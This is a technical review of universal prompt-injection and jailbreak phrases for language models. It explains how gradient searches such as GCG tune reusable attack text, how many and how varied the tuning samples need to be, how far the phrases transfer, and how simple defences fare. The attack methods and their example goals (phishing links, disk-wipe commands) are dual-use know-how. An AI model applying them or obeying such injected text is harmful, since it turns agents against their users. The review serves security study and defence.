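# Universal attack phrases for language models: how few training samples they need, how far they transfer, and what defenders can do

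## What a universal attack phrase is and why it matters

A universal attack phrase is a fixed piece of text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions regardless of what the user asked for. These phrases are most dangerous when the model reads outside material. Examples include an assistant that answers email, a program that takes questions about an uploaded file, and an agent, a model that can also call software tools to do things like send a message or make a payment. Some phrases read as ordinary prose, while others are strings of word fragments that mean nothing to a person. People find them by hand, by having one model write attacks on another, or by automatic search. Much of the recent research concerns how few examples an automatic search needs.

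Suppose an attacker can edit one document, such as a supplier's PDF brochure, but does not know who will open it or why. One employee may ask an assistant for a summary, another for a French translation, and a third for the delivery time on page four. Text written to hijack the summary may not affect the translation, so the attacker wants one addition that works in all three cases. *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) bases its threat model, the statement of what an attacker knows, controls and wants, on a similar case, in which a user may want to summarise a PDF or search it for keywords. In that threat model, the application may also join the document to other material, such as the log of an earlier conversation, so the attacker cannot predict what text will surround the addition.

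### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An application passes the model several kinds of text: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and the document or email that the request concerns. The software joins these into a single sequence, with special markers to show where each part begins (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). Beyond the markers, nothing in the model's architecture keeps the parts separate. The model relates tokens to one another through a mechanism called attention, which processes the user's request and a sentence from the document in the same way. Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, trace the vulnerability to this lack of separation,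 because whether a passage counts as material to work on or a command to carry out depends on its meaning and context, and an attacker who controls part of the text controls part of that context.

Developers intend their models to obey the system prompt and the user and to treat everything else as content. Models maintain this separation only weakly, but some do it much better than others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model withstood every attack. Resistance seemed to depend more on the model family and its training than on general capability.

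### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model serve the attacker instead of its user. In indirect injection, the attacker hides the text in a document, email or web page that the model reads. In direct injection, the attacker types it into the model's input, usually to override the developer's system prompt. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse.

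People confuse jailbreaks with indirect injections partly because both often use the same search methods. A jailbreaker is a user trying to get around the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the action the attacker wants may be innocent in other circumstances. For example, forwarding an email breaks no rule about forbidden content, but it is harmful here because the user did not ask for it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore gives no assurance that it will resist injection.

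Universality matters more for indirect injection than for jailbreaking. A jailbreaker can usually see the whole request and fit the attack to it, so a phrase that works on many requests is a convenience. Someone planting an indirect injection often cannot see the request. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025), which studies agents that read web pages, calls independence from the surrounding prompt a crucial requirement in practice.

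Studies differ in how much the attacker knows, and success rates mean little without this information. Hofer and colleagues separate access to the model from knowledge of the situation. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's internal values, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read the replies. A single-task attacker knows the exact request and the files involved, whereas a task-universal attacker has only a set of representative tasks to practise on. Both the single-task and task-universal attackers know which tools the agent has. Pasquini and colleagues assume a less informed attacker, who knows neither the user's task nor how the application inserts outside text into the prompt, though most of their work assumes white-box access. Dziemian and colleagues assume a better informed one. They describe their success rates as an upper bound on what an attacker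 could achieve in a single turn, because their participants read the preceding conversation before writing the attack and knew the precise action to aim for.

### Three kinds of universality

Writers on this subject use "universal" for at least three properties, and a phrase can have one of them without the others.

The attacker with the brochure needs a phrase that is universal across user instructions, because its wording stays fixed while the request and the data around it change. The term "universal phrase", without a qualifier, is best kept for this property. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) likewise uses "universal" for an attack that a person can apply to arbitrary inputs, and treats transfer between models separately. If a phrase tuned on some user tasks also works on other tasks on the same model, it transfers across tasks.

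A phrase is universal across attacker goals if the same text can carry many different commands. Pasquini and colleagues split an injection into a payload, which is the command in ordinary language, and an execution trigger, which is the surrounding text that makes the model treat the payload as a command. They call a trigger universal only if it works for any prompt and any payload, which combines this property with universality across instructions. Liu and colleagues begin each search from one chosen goal, so their phrases don't have to work for any other. *SoK* (2026), a paper intended to systematise the field, makes a finer distinction between the request (the behaviour the attacker wants), the goal (the category the request belongs to) and the payload (the wording of the request).

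Evidence that a trigger can be separated from its command predates chat models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) attacked a system that answered questions by copying a span of words from a paragraph. The researchers tuned a string around a false answer, then swapped in a different false answer and left the rest of the string unchanged. On "why" questions, the system gave the original false answer 31.6% of the time and the replacement 44.5% of the time, so most of the effect came from the surrounding text.

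Universality across models, or transfer, means that a phrase tuned on one model works on another. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two terms in their title, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, using "universal" for phrases that work on many requests and "transferable" for phrases that work on many models. Others do not make this distinction. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) dispute that such phrases transfer reliably between models, but most of the phrases they tuned on one class of models did work on new requests, and so were universal in the narrower sense of working on many requests.

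Some attacks partly have all three properties. Dziemian and colleagues found a cluster of 63 nearly identical texts among the successful entries to their competition, covering 21 of 41 scenarios and nine models. Each scenario had its own user task and harmful action, so both the instruction and the goal varied. The texts were small variations on a template rather than one fixed phrase. A single participant submitted all 63, so adapting a wording that worked evidently took little effort.

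In practice, universality is a matter of degree. The formal definition in *Neural Exec* covers every possible prompt, which no experiment can check. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) observe in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that some suffixes (phrases attached to the end of a request) generalise to many more unseen instructions than others found by the same search method.

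### What the search minimises

Liu and colleagues express the search for a universal phrase as a minimisation. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\min_{S}\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M} J\big(LM(I_n \oplus D_m \oplus S),\,R_{n,m}\big)$$

Here I stands for a user instruction and D for a data item, such as a document; there are N instructions and M data items. The sign ⊕ joins pieces of text into one input for the model LM. R is the response the attacker wants for a given pair of instruction and data item. J is the loss, which is near zero when the model is almost certain to give that response and large when the response is improbable. S is the phrase, the only part the search may change, and it is the same in all N × M terms of the sum. Each pair is one optimisation sample. With one instruction and one data item, the formula describes a single-use attack.

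The loss in this work is the negative logarithm of the probability of the wanted response, which helps the attacker by heavily penalising phrases that fail on any one sample. Suppose phrase A gives the wanted response a probability of 0.5 on each of two samples, while phrase B gives it 0.99 on one and 0.01 on the other. With natural logarithms, A has a total loss of about 1.4 and B of about 4.6, so the search selects A over B, although B is nearly perfect on one sample. A phrase that exploits a peculiarity of one document therefore scores badly once a second document is included. Hofer and colleagues write their universal objective as a sum of plain probabilities, under which A and B would tie, but their token search also minimises an average loss.

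Minimising the loss is harder with tokens than with pixels. A program that attacks an image classifier can darken a pixel slightly and see whether the loss falls, but it can't change a word slightly. Gradient-guided search instead uses the model's gradients, which are also used to train it, to estimate how the loss would change if a different token stood at each position in the phrase. Because the estimate is rough, the program tests a selection of the promising swaps on the model, keeps the one with the lowest total loss over the samples, and repeats the process from the new phrase. Wallace and colleagues used an early form of this search, and Zou and colleagues used a stronger one called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. Both require white-box access, which anyone has to a model with published weights but outsiders don't have to most commercial models. It is unclear how much the gradients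 help, at least for agents. When Hofer and colleagues chose the candidate swaps at random on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, the attacks succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% when they used gradients.

### How to tell whether a phrase works

To show that a phrase is universal, researchers have to test it on examples that were not used to tune it. A low loss on the tuning samples is not enough, because the phrase may have fitted the peculiarities of those samples. Zou and colleagues tuned one suffix on 25 harmful requests and then tried it on 100 others. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, it succeeded on 88% of the tuning requests and 84% of the new ones, and this small gap is the reason to believe that the suffix was general.

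The gap is not always small, and suffixes that do better in tuning can even transfer worse. *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper about a defence, took suffixes that GCG had each tuned on a single request and tried them on other requests. Suffixes that ended the search with a high loss, meaning they were poor solutions for their own request, transferred in 71.3% of attempts, compared with 46.3% for those with a low loss. The paper hypothesises that this is due to overfitting, since a suffix may depend more on one prompt's particular tokens the longer it is tuned on that prompt. Zou and colleagues saw something similar in transfer between models. In one search, success on commercial systems rose during the first half and then fell as tuning continued.

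The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Rates from different papers should be compared with care, because papers differ in what they count as a success and which cases they include in the total. Zou and colleagues count any reasonable attempt to comply with a harmful request as a success, which sometimes takes human judgement. Liu and colleagues look for a fixed keyword in the response and, for goals that should blend in with the user's task, also use a second model to check whether the response is relevant to what the user wanted. Hofer and colleagues use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, banking, travel and Slack tasks, in which a program inspects the simulated accounts afterwards to see whether the email was sent or the money transferred. This check is the strictest of the three, since reporting a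 transfer without making it does not count.

A success rate can depend just as much on which attacks are counted. The 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition is a share of all attempts, including clumsy and exploratory ones. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of attacks that had each beaten at least one model, the rates for the same models rose from 0.5% to 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 8.5% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An average can also hide how many different tasks and goals an attack works on. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, the best universal attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in only 4.7% of trials, but over four independent searches they succeeded at least once on 30% of the combinations of user task and attacker goal.

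### Why reuse raises the risk

A phrase that works regardless of the user's instruction helps an attacker in several ways, first by reducing how much the attacker must learn about the victim. A targeted attack ordinarily requires finding out things such as what an employee will ask, which files are open, and what the system prompt contains. A universal phrase removes much of that work. Hofer and colleagues point out that an agent's input normally already contains the tool descriptions and other details that a harmful action requires, so the phrase only has to make the agent use them. The attacker still needs some knowledge of the model, or at least access to it or to a similar enough one.

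The cost of the search also matters less when the attacker can spread it over many uses. Let C be the cost of finding a phrase, E the number of exposures (times a model reads it) and p the success rate. The expected number of successes is E × p, so the search cost per success is C / (E × p). The following figures are invented and leave out the cost of planting the text.

| Phrase | Search cost | Exposures | Success rate | Expected successes | Cost per success |
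|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use | $100 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | $200 |
| Reusable | $1,500 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | $15 |
| Reusable, weaker | $1,500 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | $150 |

The reusable phrase takes fifteen times as much effort to find as the single-use phrase and succeeds only 10% of the time, but each success still takes far less effort overall. It becomes more efficient than the single-use phrase after 75 exposures. At a 1% success rate, that number rises to 750, which is not many for a web page or a mass email. A defender who lowers the success rate from 10% to 1% therefore reduces harm tenfold, but the attack is still worth the effort.

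Real measurements suggest that the invented figures, if anything, understate the advantage of a universal phrase. Hofer and colleagues timed two search methods. When one language model wrote and revised attacks on another, the search took about 0.6 hours for a single task and 2.4 hours for a universal phrase. With GCG, it took about 1.5 and 21.9 hours. On Qwen3-4B, the universal phrases succeeded about as often as the single-task ones, at 45.2% against 44.6% for the model-written attacks and 24.1% against 23.0% for GCG. The universal phrase therefore takes less search time per success after about four exposures for model-written attacks and about fourteen for GCG. This calculation is crude because it ignores fees for the attacking model, and the universal success rates include some tasks that were used in the search. Qwen3-4B is also a small model that is easy to attack.

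Finally, a phrase is only text, so whoever finds it can pass it on. When Wallace and colleagues introduced universal triggers, they noted that anyone can use one without access to the model and without the skill or equipment to run a search. For the second user, C is close to zero. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, likewise tie the greater threat to the fact that one trigger can be used on every input. But a fixed text that appears in a thousand places is easier to notice and block than a thousand different ones, so E may turn out much smaller than attackers hoped.

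E is large for agents in wide use. Dziemian and colleagues note that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, so even low success rates are a real risk. Their rates can't be used directly in the formula, because they describe many people trying many texts while seeing the full conversation. The formula needs the success rate of a single text sent by an attacker who can't see the conversation.

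### From text classifiers to chat models

The idea came from computer vision, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had introduced universal perturbations, single alterations that make a classifier err when applied to any image. Wallace and colleagues carried the idea over to text in 2019. They found three words that cut a film-review classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of them. For models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, a single word could cut accuracy on one class of examples from about 90% to below 1%. For GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, they found a short nonsensical string that triggered racist output whatever the user's text. They tuned the string on the smallest released version of GPT-2, where 63% of the samples were explicitly racist, and it worked nearly as well on a larger version, where 58% were.

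Wallace and colleagues could partly explain these results. In the sentence-pair task, the effective words were ones that happened to accompany a particular label in the training data, and the models had learned that association. The question-answering system tended to pick whatever looked like the right type of answer, such as a date for a "when" question or a name for a "who" question. These models and their training sets were narrow, so the same weaknesses would not necessarily appear in general-purpose chat models trained to refuse harmful requests.

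Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that universal phrases existed for those models as well. An attack on a classifier can aim at a fixed wrong label, but every harmful request has a different answer, so they searched for a suffix that would make the model begin its reply with compliant words, reasoning that a model that has begun to comply will tend to continue. They added requests to the search one at a time, each only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. When they tried suffixes tuned on open models against commercial systems of the time, they reported success rates of 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2, counting a request as broken if any of several suffixes succeeded.

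By early 2024, two groups had applied the method, previously used for jailbreaks, to prompt injection, and they took opposite views of how much data it needed. Pasquini and colleagues held that a universal trigger requires large and varied data, and assembled about 50,000 instructions as possible payloads and around a million possible prompts to place them in. Liu and colleagues tuned their phrases on five samples. In earlier work, Wallace and colleagues had used 2,000 examples for the question-answering attack, and Zou and colleagues had used 25 requests.

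## A phrase tuned on five samples

The figure of five samples comes from the March 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues. They searched for phrases on Llama-2-7b-chat and tested them on the same model, which they chose because earlier research had found it about as robust as closed commercial models. The model is now several generations old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

The test covered seven language tasks: deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, correcting grammar, detecting hate speech, judging whether one sentence follows from another, judging sentiment, detecting spam, and summarising. Each task had 200 test items, 1,400 in all. The system prompt set the task, and the item stood in for outside material that an attacker had altered. The phrase was about a paragraph long and always came at the end of the item. Many items were no longer than a sentence or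 a text message, so the phrase could be longer than the item itself.

Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for examples of harmful replies with a danger rating from 1 to 10, kept those rated 5 or higher, and adapted them into 15 goals for the attacker. Some goals were to send the user to an attacker's website, while others were to tell the user to switch off antivirus software or run a command that would wipe a disk. The model could only write text, so a success meant that the harmful words appeared in the reply, not that anyone or anything acted on them.

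### Three objectives

The 15 goals fall into three groups of five, according to how much of the user's task the model still performs. Suppose the user has asked for a summary of a document.

- With a fixed reply (the "static" objective), the model ignores the request and gives the attacker's message, such as a false warning that the software is out of date.
- With a fixed opening ("semi-dynamic"), the model gives the attacker's message first and then summarises the document.
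- With a woven-in statement ("dynamic"), the model gives a reply about the summary that contains something false, for example that it can't summarise the document until the user sends some private information.

Liu and colleagues consider the woven-in statement the most dangerous because the whole reply fits the conversation, which makes it harder to detect. They treat stealing a system prompt as a variant of the fixed opening, in which the model repeats its earlier instructions.

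When the objective is a fixed reply, the wanted response R in the formula for a universal phrase is the same sentence every time. For the other two objectives, R includes the user's instruction, so it changes with each task, and the phrase has to make the model copy the instruction from elsewhere in its input. This may be one reason these objectives proved harder.

### Success rates

The table gives the share of test items on which the phrases succeeded according to a keyword check.

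| User's task | Instruction used in tuning? | Fixed reply | Fixed opening | Woven-in statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentences | Yes | 84% | 14% | 70% |
| Grammar correction | Yes | 92% | 52% | 30% |
| Hate-speech detection | Yes | 96% | 16% | 14% |
| Sentence inference | Yes | 72% | 10% | 64% |
| Sentiment analysis | Yes | 94% | 50% | 50% |
| Spam detection | No | 92% | 50% | 10% |
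| Summarisation | No | 36% | 68% | 32% |
| Average | | 81% | 37% | 39% |

For the fixed opening and the woven-in statement, Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 check whether replies containing the keyword were relevant. This lowered the average success rates only slightly, from 37% to 35% for the opening and from 39% to 34% for the statement. The paper's headline success rate of 50% is the average of 35%, 34% and the 81% for fixed replies. An attacker who also wanted the user to receive a relevant answer would therefore have succeeded only about a third of the time.

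The GPT-4 check was fairly crude. It classified each reply as an answer or a refusal, but one of the woven-in goals was to tell the user that the task could not be done yet. A reply that achieved that goal could look like a refusal, so the check may have missed some successes. It also did not measure whether a person would believe the reply.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence. All 21 task-level rates are even-numbered percentages, which would be unlikely with 200 items per task. Using 50 cases per task would produce this pattern, but that number is only a guess. With 50 cases, a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

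The search algorithm was GCG with momentum, so each step also used the gradients from earlier steps. Momentum raised the average success rate for the fixed opening from 21% to 37%. The high success rate for the fixed reply did not depend on momentum, since it was already 79% with ordinary GCG and rose only to 81%.

### What the number five shows

Liu and colleagues describe their five samples as 0.3% of the test data. This percentage depends on the size of the test set, so it doesn't measure how many samples a search needs. If they had tested the same phrases on 14,000 items, the percentage would have been ten times smaller, but the phrases would have been no better and the tuning no more efficient. A larger test set does make the measured success rate more precise.

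Liu and colleagues did not vary the number of samples, so the experiment also can't show whether five is the minimum or even a good choice. One sample might have been enough for the fixed reply, and fifty might have greatly improved the fixed opening. Later experiments on the number and variety of samples address this question more directly.

The choice of samples may matter as much as the number. The five tuning samples covered five of the seven task instructions, so each presumably came from a different task. If so, the set was varied, and five sentiment-analysis examples might have produced phrases that transferred much less widely. In *Efficient Universal Goal Hijacking with Semantics-guided Prompt Organization*, Huang, Wang and colleagues criticise earlier work for concentrating on the search algorithm and overlooking the choice of prompts.

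For five of the tasks, which account for 1,000 of the 1,400 test items, the model received new data with an instruction that the search had already used. Only spam detection and summarisation tested the phrases on new instructions.

Results on those two tasks were mixed. Fixed replies succeeded on 92% of the spam items but only 36% of the summarisation items, the lowest rate of any task. For the fixed opening, summarisation had the highest rate and spam detection was above average. For the woven-in statement, both were below average. Liu and colleagues write that their method "maintains its performance" on unseen instructions, but two tasks are too few to separate the effect of a new instruction from the difficulty of the task. Spam detection also closely resembles hate-speech detection, which was in the tuning data, because in both the model labels a short text.

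The experiment shows that a search with very little data can find phrases that work beyond that data. A 36% success rate on an instruction not used in the tuning would be a serious security failure in any real application. It is unclear how much of the success depended on the tuning data containing similar instructions.

### Why the hand-written attacks all failed

Liu and colleagues compared their phrases with three hand-written attacks. The first was a plain request for the reply the attacker wanted. The second, the "combined" attack, joined several well-known tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already complete. The third used long runs of repeated characters, a method that had worked well in an online prompt injection game. All three scored zero on every task and every objective.

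The strict success criterion could account for some of these zeros. When the objective was a fixed reply, the response had to match the attacker's message exactly, so a response that added a polite introduction would have counted as a failed attack. This favoured the tuned phrases, because the search had optimised them to make the model produce that message and then stop. However, the hand-written attacks also scored zero on the other two objectives, where the response only had to contain a keyword, such as the address of the attacker's website. Even a reply that warned the user about the website would have passed that check.

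The attacker's goals probably mattered more. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), which used the same seven tasks, tested the combined attack with harmless goals. Each goal was to make the model do another of the seven tasks instead of the user's, such as judging the sentiment of a different sentence. The attack scored an average of 0.62 out of 1 across ten models, including Llama-2-7b-chat. The comparison with zero is loose, because the score measured how well the models performed the injected task and the average includes much larger models. Still, training a model to refuse harmful requests would make it less likely to recommend a destructive command without making it less likely to correct someone's grammar.

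Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation and conclude that earlier attacks lose their effectiveness when the goal is malicious. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because they tested only one model and a few wordings. Their own method also searched using repeated feedback from the model, while they ran the hand-written attacks unchanged. A fairer comparison would have let a person revise the hand-written attacks after each failure.

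Later experiments show how much the result depends on the setting. *FlipJev* (2026), a study of models that give a fixed type of decision such as yes or no, tested five common hand-written injections on documents from 11 datasets. None of the 1,620 document-injection pairs changed the model's decision, although the attacker only wanted a wrong label. Hand-written attacks did far better in *LongPIBench* (2026), by Liu, Jia and colleagues, whose first author is a different Liu. When synthetic research papers included a direct request for a high score, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave that score every time, compared with 3% of the time without the request.

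### Five simple defences

Liu and colleagues also tested their fixed-reply phrases against five defences that require no retraining. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* had tested the same defences on GPT-4 with the hand-written combined attack. The table shows those earlier results, averaged over the seven user tasks. The last column shows how each defence changed GPT-4's score on the user's own tasks when there was no attack.

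| Defence | How it works | Attack score | Change in the user's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.75 | |
| Paraphrasing | A model rewrites the outside text first | 0.21 | −0.14 |
| Retokenisation | The software breaks tokens into smaller pieces | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| Data isolation | Quotation marks or other delimiters enclose the outside text | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| Warning | The prompt tells the model to ignore instructions in the outside text | 0.38 | −0.02 |
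| Sandwich | A reminder of the user's task follows the outside text | 0.46 | −0.06 |

All five reduced the success of the hand-written attack, but none came close to stopping it. Paraphrasing worked best and also did the most damage to the user's tasks. For grammar correction, it cut GPT-4's score from 0.48 to 0.01, because the model no longer received the sentence the user wanted corrected.

The defences reduced the tuned phrases' success rate by 32% overall, which would be a fall from 81% to about 55% if the reduction is relative. Liu and colleagues report that data isolation, warnings and the sandwich reminder consistently failed, and they attribute this to the phrases' universality. A phrase that works across many instructions and documents will often still work when a defender adds a sentence or quotation marks. Paraphrasing and retokenisation change the phrase itself, so a phrase that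 depends on exact tokens may stop working.

The researchers then ran an adaptive attack, tuning the phrases again with the defences in place, still on five samples. They used expectation over transformation, a technique borrowed from attacks on image recognition. The search scores each candidate phrase on inputs the defence has already altered, so it favours phrases that work on average after the alteration.

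Liu and colleagues describe the outcome inconsistently. They write that the retuned attack was even more effective than the attack with no defence, but also that it recovered to 85% of its original performance, which would be a success rate of about 69%. In their figure caption, they say only that the retuned attack was more effective "in certain instances". Most plausibly, it exceeded the undefended result in some cases but fell short of it on average. Even so, a defender who had tested only the original phrases would have overestimated the protection.

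In their conclusion, Liu and colleagues claim success "regardless of the presence of defenses", but they also admit that the phrases are vulnerable to detection by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Strings of unrelated word fragments have high perplexity. Liu and colleagues give no figures for this defence, so their claim rests on tests that left out the one they expected to work. They object that it takes a lot of computation because it needs at least one additional run of a model, but they tested paraphrasing, which also needs an additional run.

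### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the five-sample experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest thing to a replication is in *LongPIBench*, which uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, and documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. *LongPIBench* used GCG to tune a single separator, a string placed between the document and an instruction in ordinary language, and reused it on other documents with the same attacker goal. The paper left out the 2024 attack itself on the grounds that such methods are conceptually similar to the ones it included.

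The reusable separator got the model to give research papers a high score and shortlist job applicants in 100% of cases, insert an attacker's link into 71% of email summaries, and approve 87% of code changes. Tuning the attack separately for each document left the first two rates at 100% and raised the others to 81% and 92%, so reusing one string lowered the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. These results support the idea that universal phrases work on a newer model and much longer documents, but the experiment did not test how few samples the search needs.

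The same experiments also raise doubts about how much the search adds. A hand-written message claiming to come from someone in authority, such as the organisers of a conference, succeeded at almost the same rates on the same model (100%, 100%, 70% and 87%). It needed no gradients or tuning samples. On GPT-5.6, a much more recent commercial model, it succeeded in 61% of cases on average, compared with 8% without an attack.

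In other settings, automated methods have kept a clear lead. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning attack, in which a model learns from its successes and failures how to write injections. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, it succeeded in 39.6% of AgentDojo cases, while the best hand-written template succeeded in 8%. How much an automatic search helps thus depends on how good the hand-written alternative is, and the alternatives that scored zero in 2024 were easy to beat.

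## How the number and variety of samples change the result

Liu and colleagues tuned every phrase on five samples. Huang and colleagues (ACL 2025) changed both the number and the variety of samples. The success rate on 1,000 test prompts rose from about 46% with 10 varied samples to about 93% with 50, but it was 5% when all 50 samples were versions of one question.

In this experiment, the attacker adds a fixed suffix to whatever the user types, which differs slightly from hiding text in a document. The attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular harmful reply, word for word. Huang and colleagues chose this strict criterion because a single changed word can alter what a sentence means. For example, changing the brand name can turn praise for one cola into praise for its rival. The prompts came from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. Most of the experiments used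 Llama-2-7b-chat, as Liu and colleagues did. The success rates therefore describe an older model, but comparisons between sample sets are still informative because the model stayed the same.

Simple attacks failed more often than they worked. Huang and colleagues tuned a suffix on a single prompt and tried it on the test set. They did this with 50 different prompts, and the average success rate was 0.6%. A plain written instruction to ignore the user's sentence and print a false security warning succeeded on 6.3% of the prompts. When the warning was replaced with a harmless sentence about water, the instruction succeeded on 39.9%, so the model's training against harmful content probably explains much of the difference.

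### Success with 10 to 80 prompts

Huang and colleagues varied the number of tuning prompts for one target reply, a threatening message. The table gives the share of test prompts that produced exactly this reply, as reported in the ACL version and in the earlier preprint, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Semantic-guided Prompt Organization for Universal Goal Hijacking against LLMs*.

| Tuning prompts | ACL version | Preprint |
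|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 87.0% |
| 30 | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| 40 | 86.6% | 78.3% |
| 50 | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| 60 | 85.7% | |
| 70 | 90.7% | |
| 80 | 88.2% | |

In the preprint, success falls by 11 percentage points between 20 and 30 prompts, and Huang and colleagues suggested that 20 might be enough for this target. Their selection method adds prompts one at a time, so if they used it here, the set of 30 contained all of the first 20, and it is hard to see why ten more would make a phrase worse on unseen prompts. The drop more likely arose because two searches can end at phrases of different quality even when the data are nearly the same.

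The ACL version supports this reading. Its figure for 20 prompts is 12 points lower than the preprint's and its figure for 40 is 8 points higher, with no explanation for either change. The preprint's dip is gone, and a new one appears after 50 prompts. If the new figures come from rerunning the search, a rerun can change the result as much as doubling the number of prompts from 20 to 40 does.

Huang and colleagues also tuned a suffix on each of five random sets of 50 prompts, for the same target. The success rates were 80.0%, 81.4%, 83.7%, 86.1% and 90.1%, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. Testing on 1,000 prompts gives a margin of error of only about 2.5 points at these rates, so most of the spread must come from the choice of training prompts and the course of the search, which the experiment does not separate. Given this variation, the fall from 92.6% with 50 prompts to 85.7%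 with 60 is unremarkable. The rise from 46.4% to at least 75% between 10 and 20 prompts is too large to dismiss as the same variation.

For this target, 10 prompts were too few, and using more than about 40 added little. A more precise estimate of where the gains level off would require repeated searches. With a standard deviation of 4 points, reliably detecting a 5-point difference would take about ten searches at each number of prompts.

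Adding prompts also required little extra computation. Huang and colleagues measured computation by adding up the number of prompts the search processed at each step. The search with 50 prompts took only about 1.5 times as much computation as the search with 10, and the one with 40 took half as much as the one with 20. The amount varies irregularly because the search begins with one prompt and adds another only when the suffix works on most of the current ones, so a good early suffix saves a lot of work. The strictness of this rule mattered as much as the number of prompts. With 50 prompts, the success rate was 24.7% under the loosest rule they tried and 93.0% under the strictest.

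More samples also helped in a jailbreak experiment. In *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025), suffixes tuned on five harmful questions generalised better to unseen questions than suffixes tuned on one.

### Fifty prompts that were worth fewer than ten

To test the effect of variety, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 50 versions of a request for three tips on staying healthy, then tuned a suffix on them with the same method and threatening target. The suffix succeeded on 5% of the test prompts, compared with 80% to 90% for suffixes tuned on random sets of the same size. This was a single run, but the gap is many times larger than the variation between runs.

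Repetition adds little because the search minimises a sum with one term for each sample. If all 50 samples are nearly the same, the sum is about 50 times the loss on one of them, so the same phrase minimises both. When the samples are all questions about health, a phrase can depend on some peculiarity of those questions without increasing the sum.

Statisticians describe this situation with the idea of an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the related ones actually collected. Asking 50 members of one political club how they will vote says less about the country than asking 50 strangers. For estimating an average, the standard formula is:

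$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the number of observations and ρ is the average correlation between them. All n observations count in full if ρ is 0, but together they count as only one if ρ is 1.

Huang and colleagues did not use this formula, but they measured a related quantity, the similarity between the model's internal representations of pairs of prompts, on a scale where 1 means that the representations point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.79 among the health questions and 0.31 among the 50 varied prompts. Using these values for ρ gives effective sample sizes of about 1.3 and 3.1.

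These two numbers should not be taken literally. The formula is meant for estimating an average from correlated samples, but here it was applied to a search for a phrase, with similarity between representations in place of the correlation. It would also count 10 varied prompts as about 2.6, nearly the same as it gives for 50, yet in the experiment the success rate with 50 was twice as high. The measured success rates are a better guide to the value of the 50 health questions. For the same target, a suffix tuned on one prompt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and a suffix tuned on 10 varied prompts succeeded 46.4% of the time. The health questions gave a success rate of 5%, so they were worth more than one prompt but far fewer than 10 varied ones.

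Readers can tell little from a sample count about how general a phrase will be unless the paper also describes how the samples differ. Attackers can easily get varied samples, since everyday prompts on many subjects are free to download. A lack of variety is more likely to mislead testers. If a company tunes its test attacks on 50 variations of one customer question and those attacks fail on other questions, it has learned little about whether a better-tuned phrase would succeed.

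### Beyond avoiding near-copies

More varied samples did not always produce a better phrase. Huang and colleagues built their main set of 50 by repeatedly choosing, from a pool of 1,000 Alpaca prompts, the one least similar to those already in the set. This gave a success rate of 92.6%. When they instead chose prompts that resembled one another, success was still 82.8%, which is less than 2 points below the average for the five random sets and higher than two of them.

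This is probably because Alpaca is varied. Even a deliberately similar selection from it probably covers several subjects and kinds of request, while the health questions covered only one. Huang and colleagues give no similarity score for the low-diversity set, so this is a guess. If it is right, most of the benefit comes from avoiding near-copies, and further variety adds much less.

Another way of seeking variety did worse than random selection. Huang and colleagues sorted the pool into 50 clusters by meaning and took one prompt from each. The resulting phrase succeeded on 77.1% of the test prompts, fewer than the phrases from any of the random sets. They attribute this to the difficulty of sorting prompts by meaning, but the low score could also be due to chance because there was only one run.

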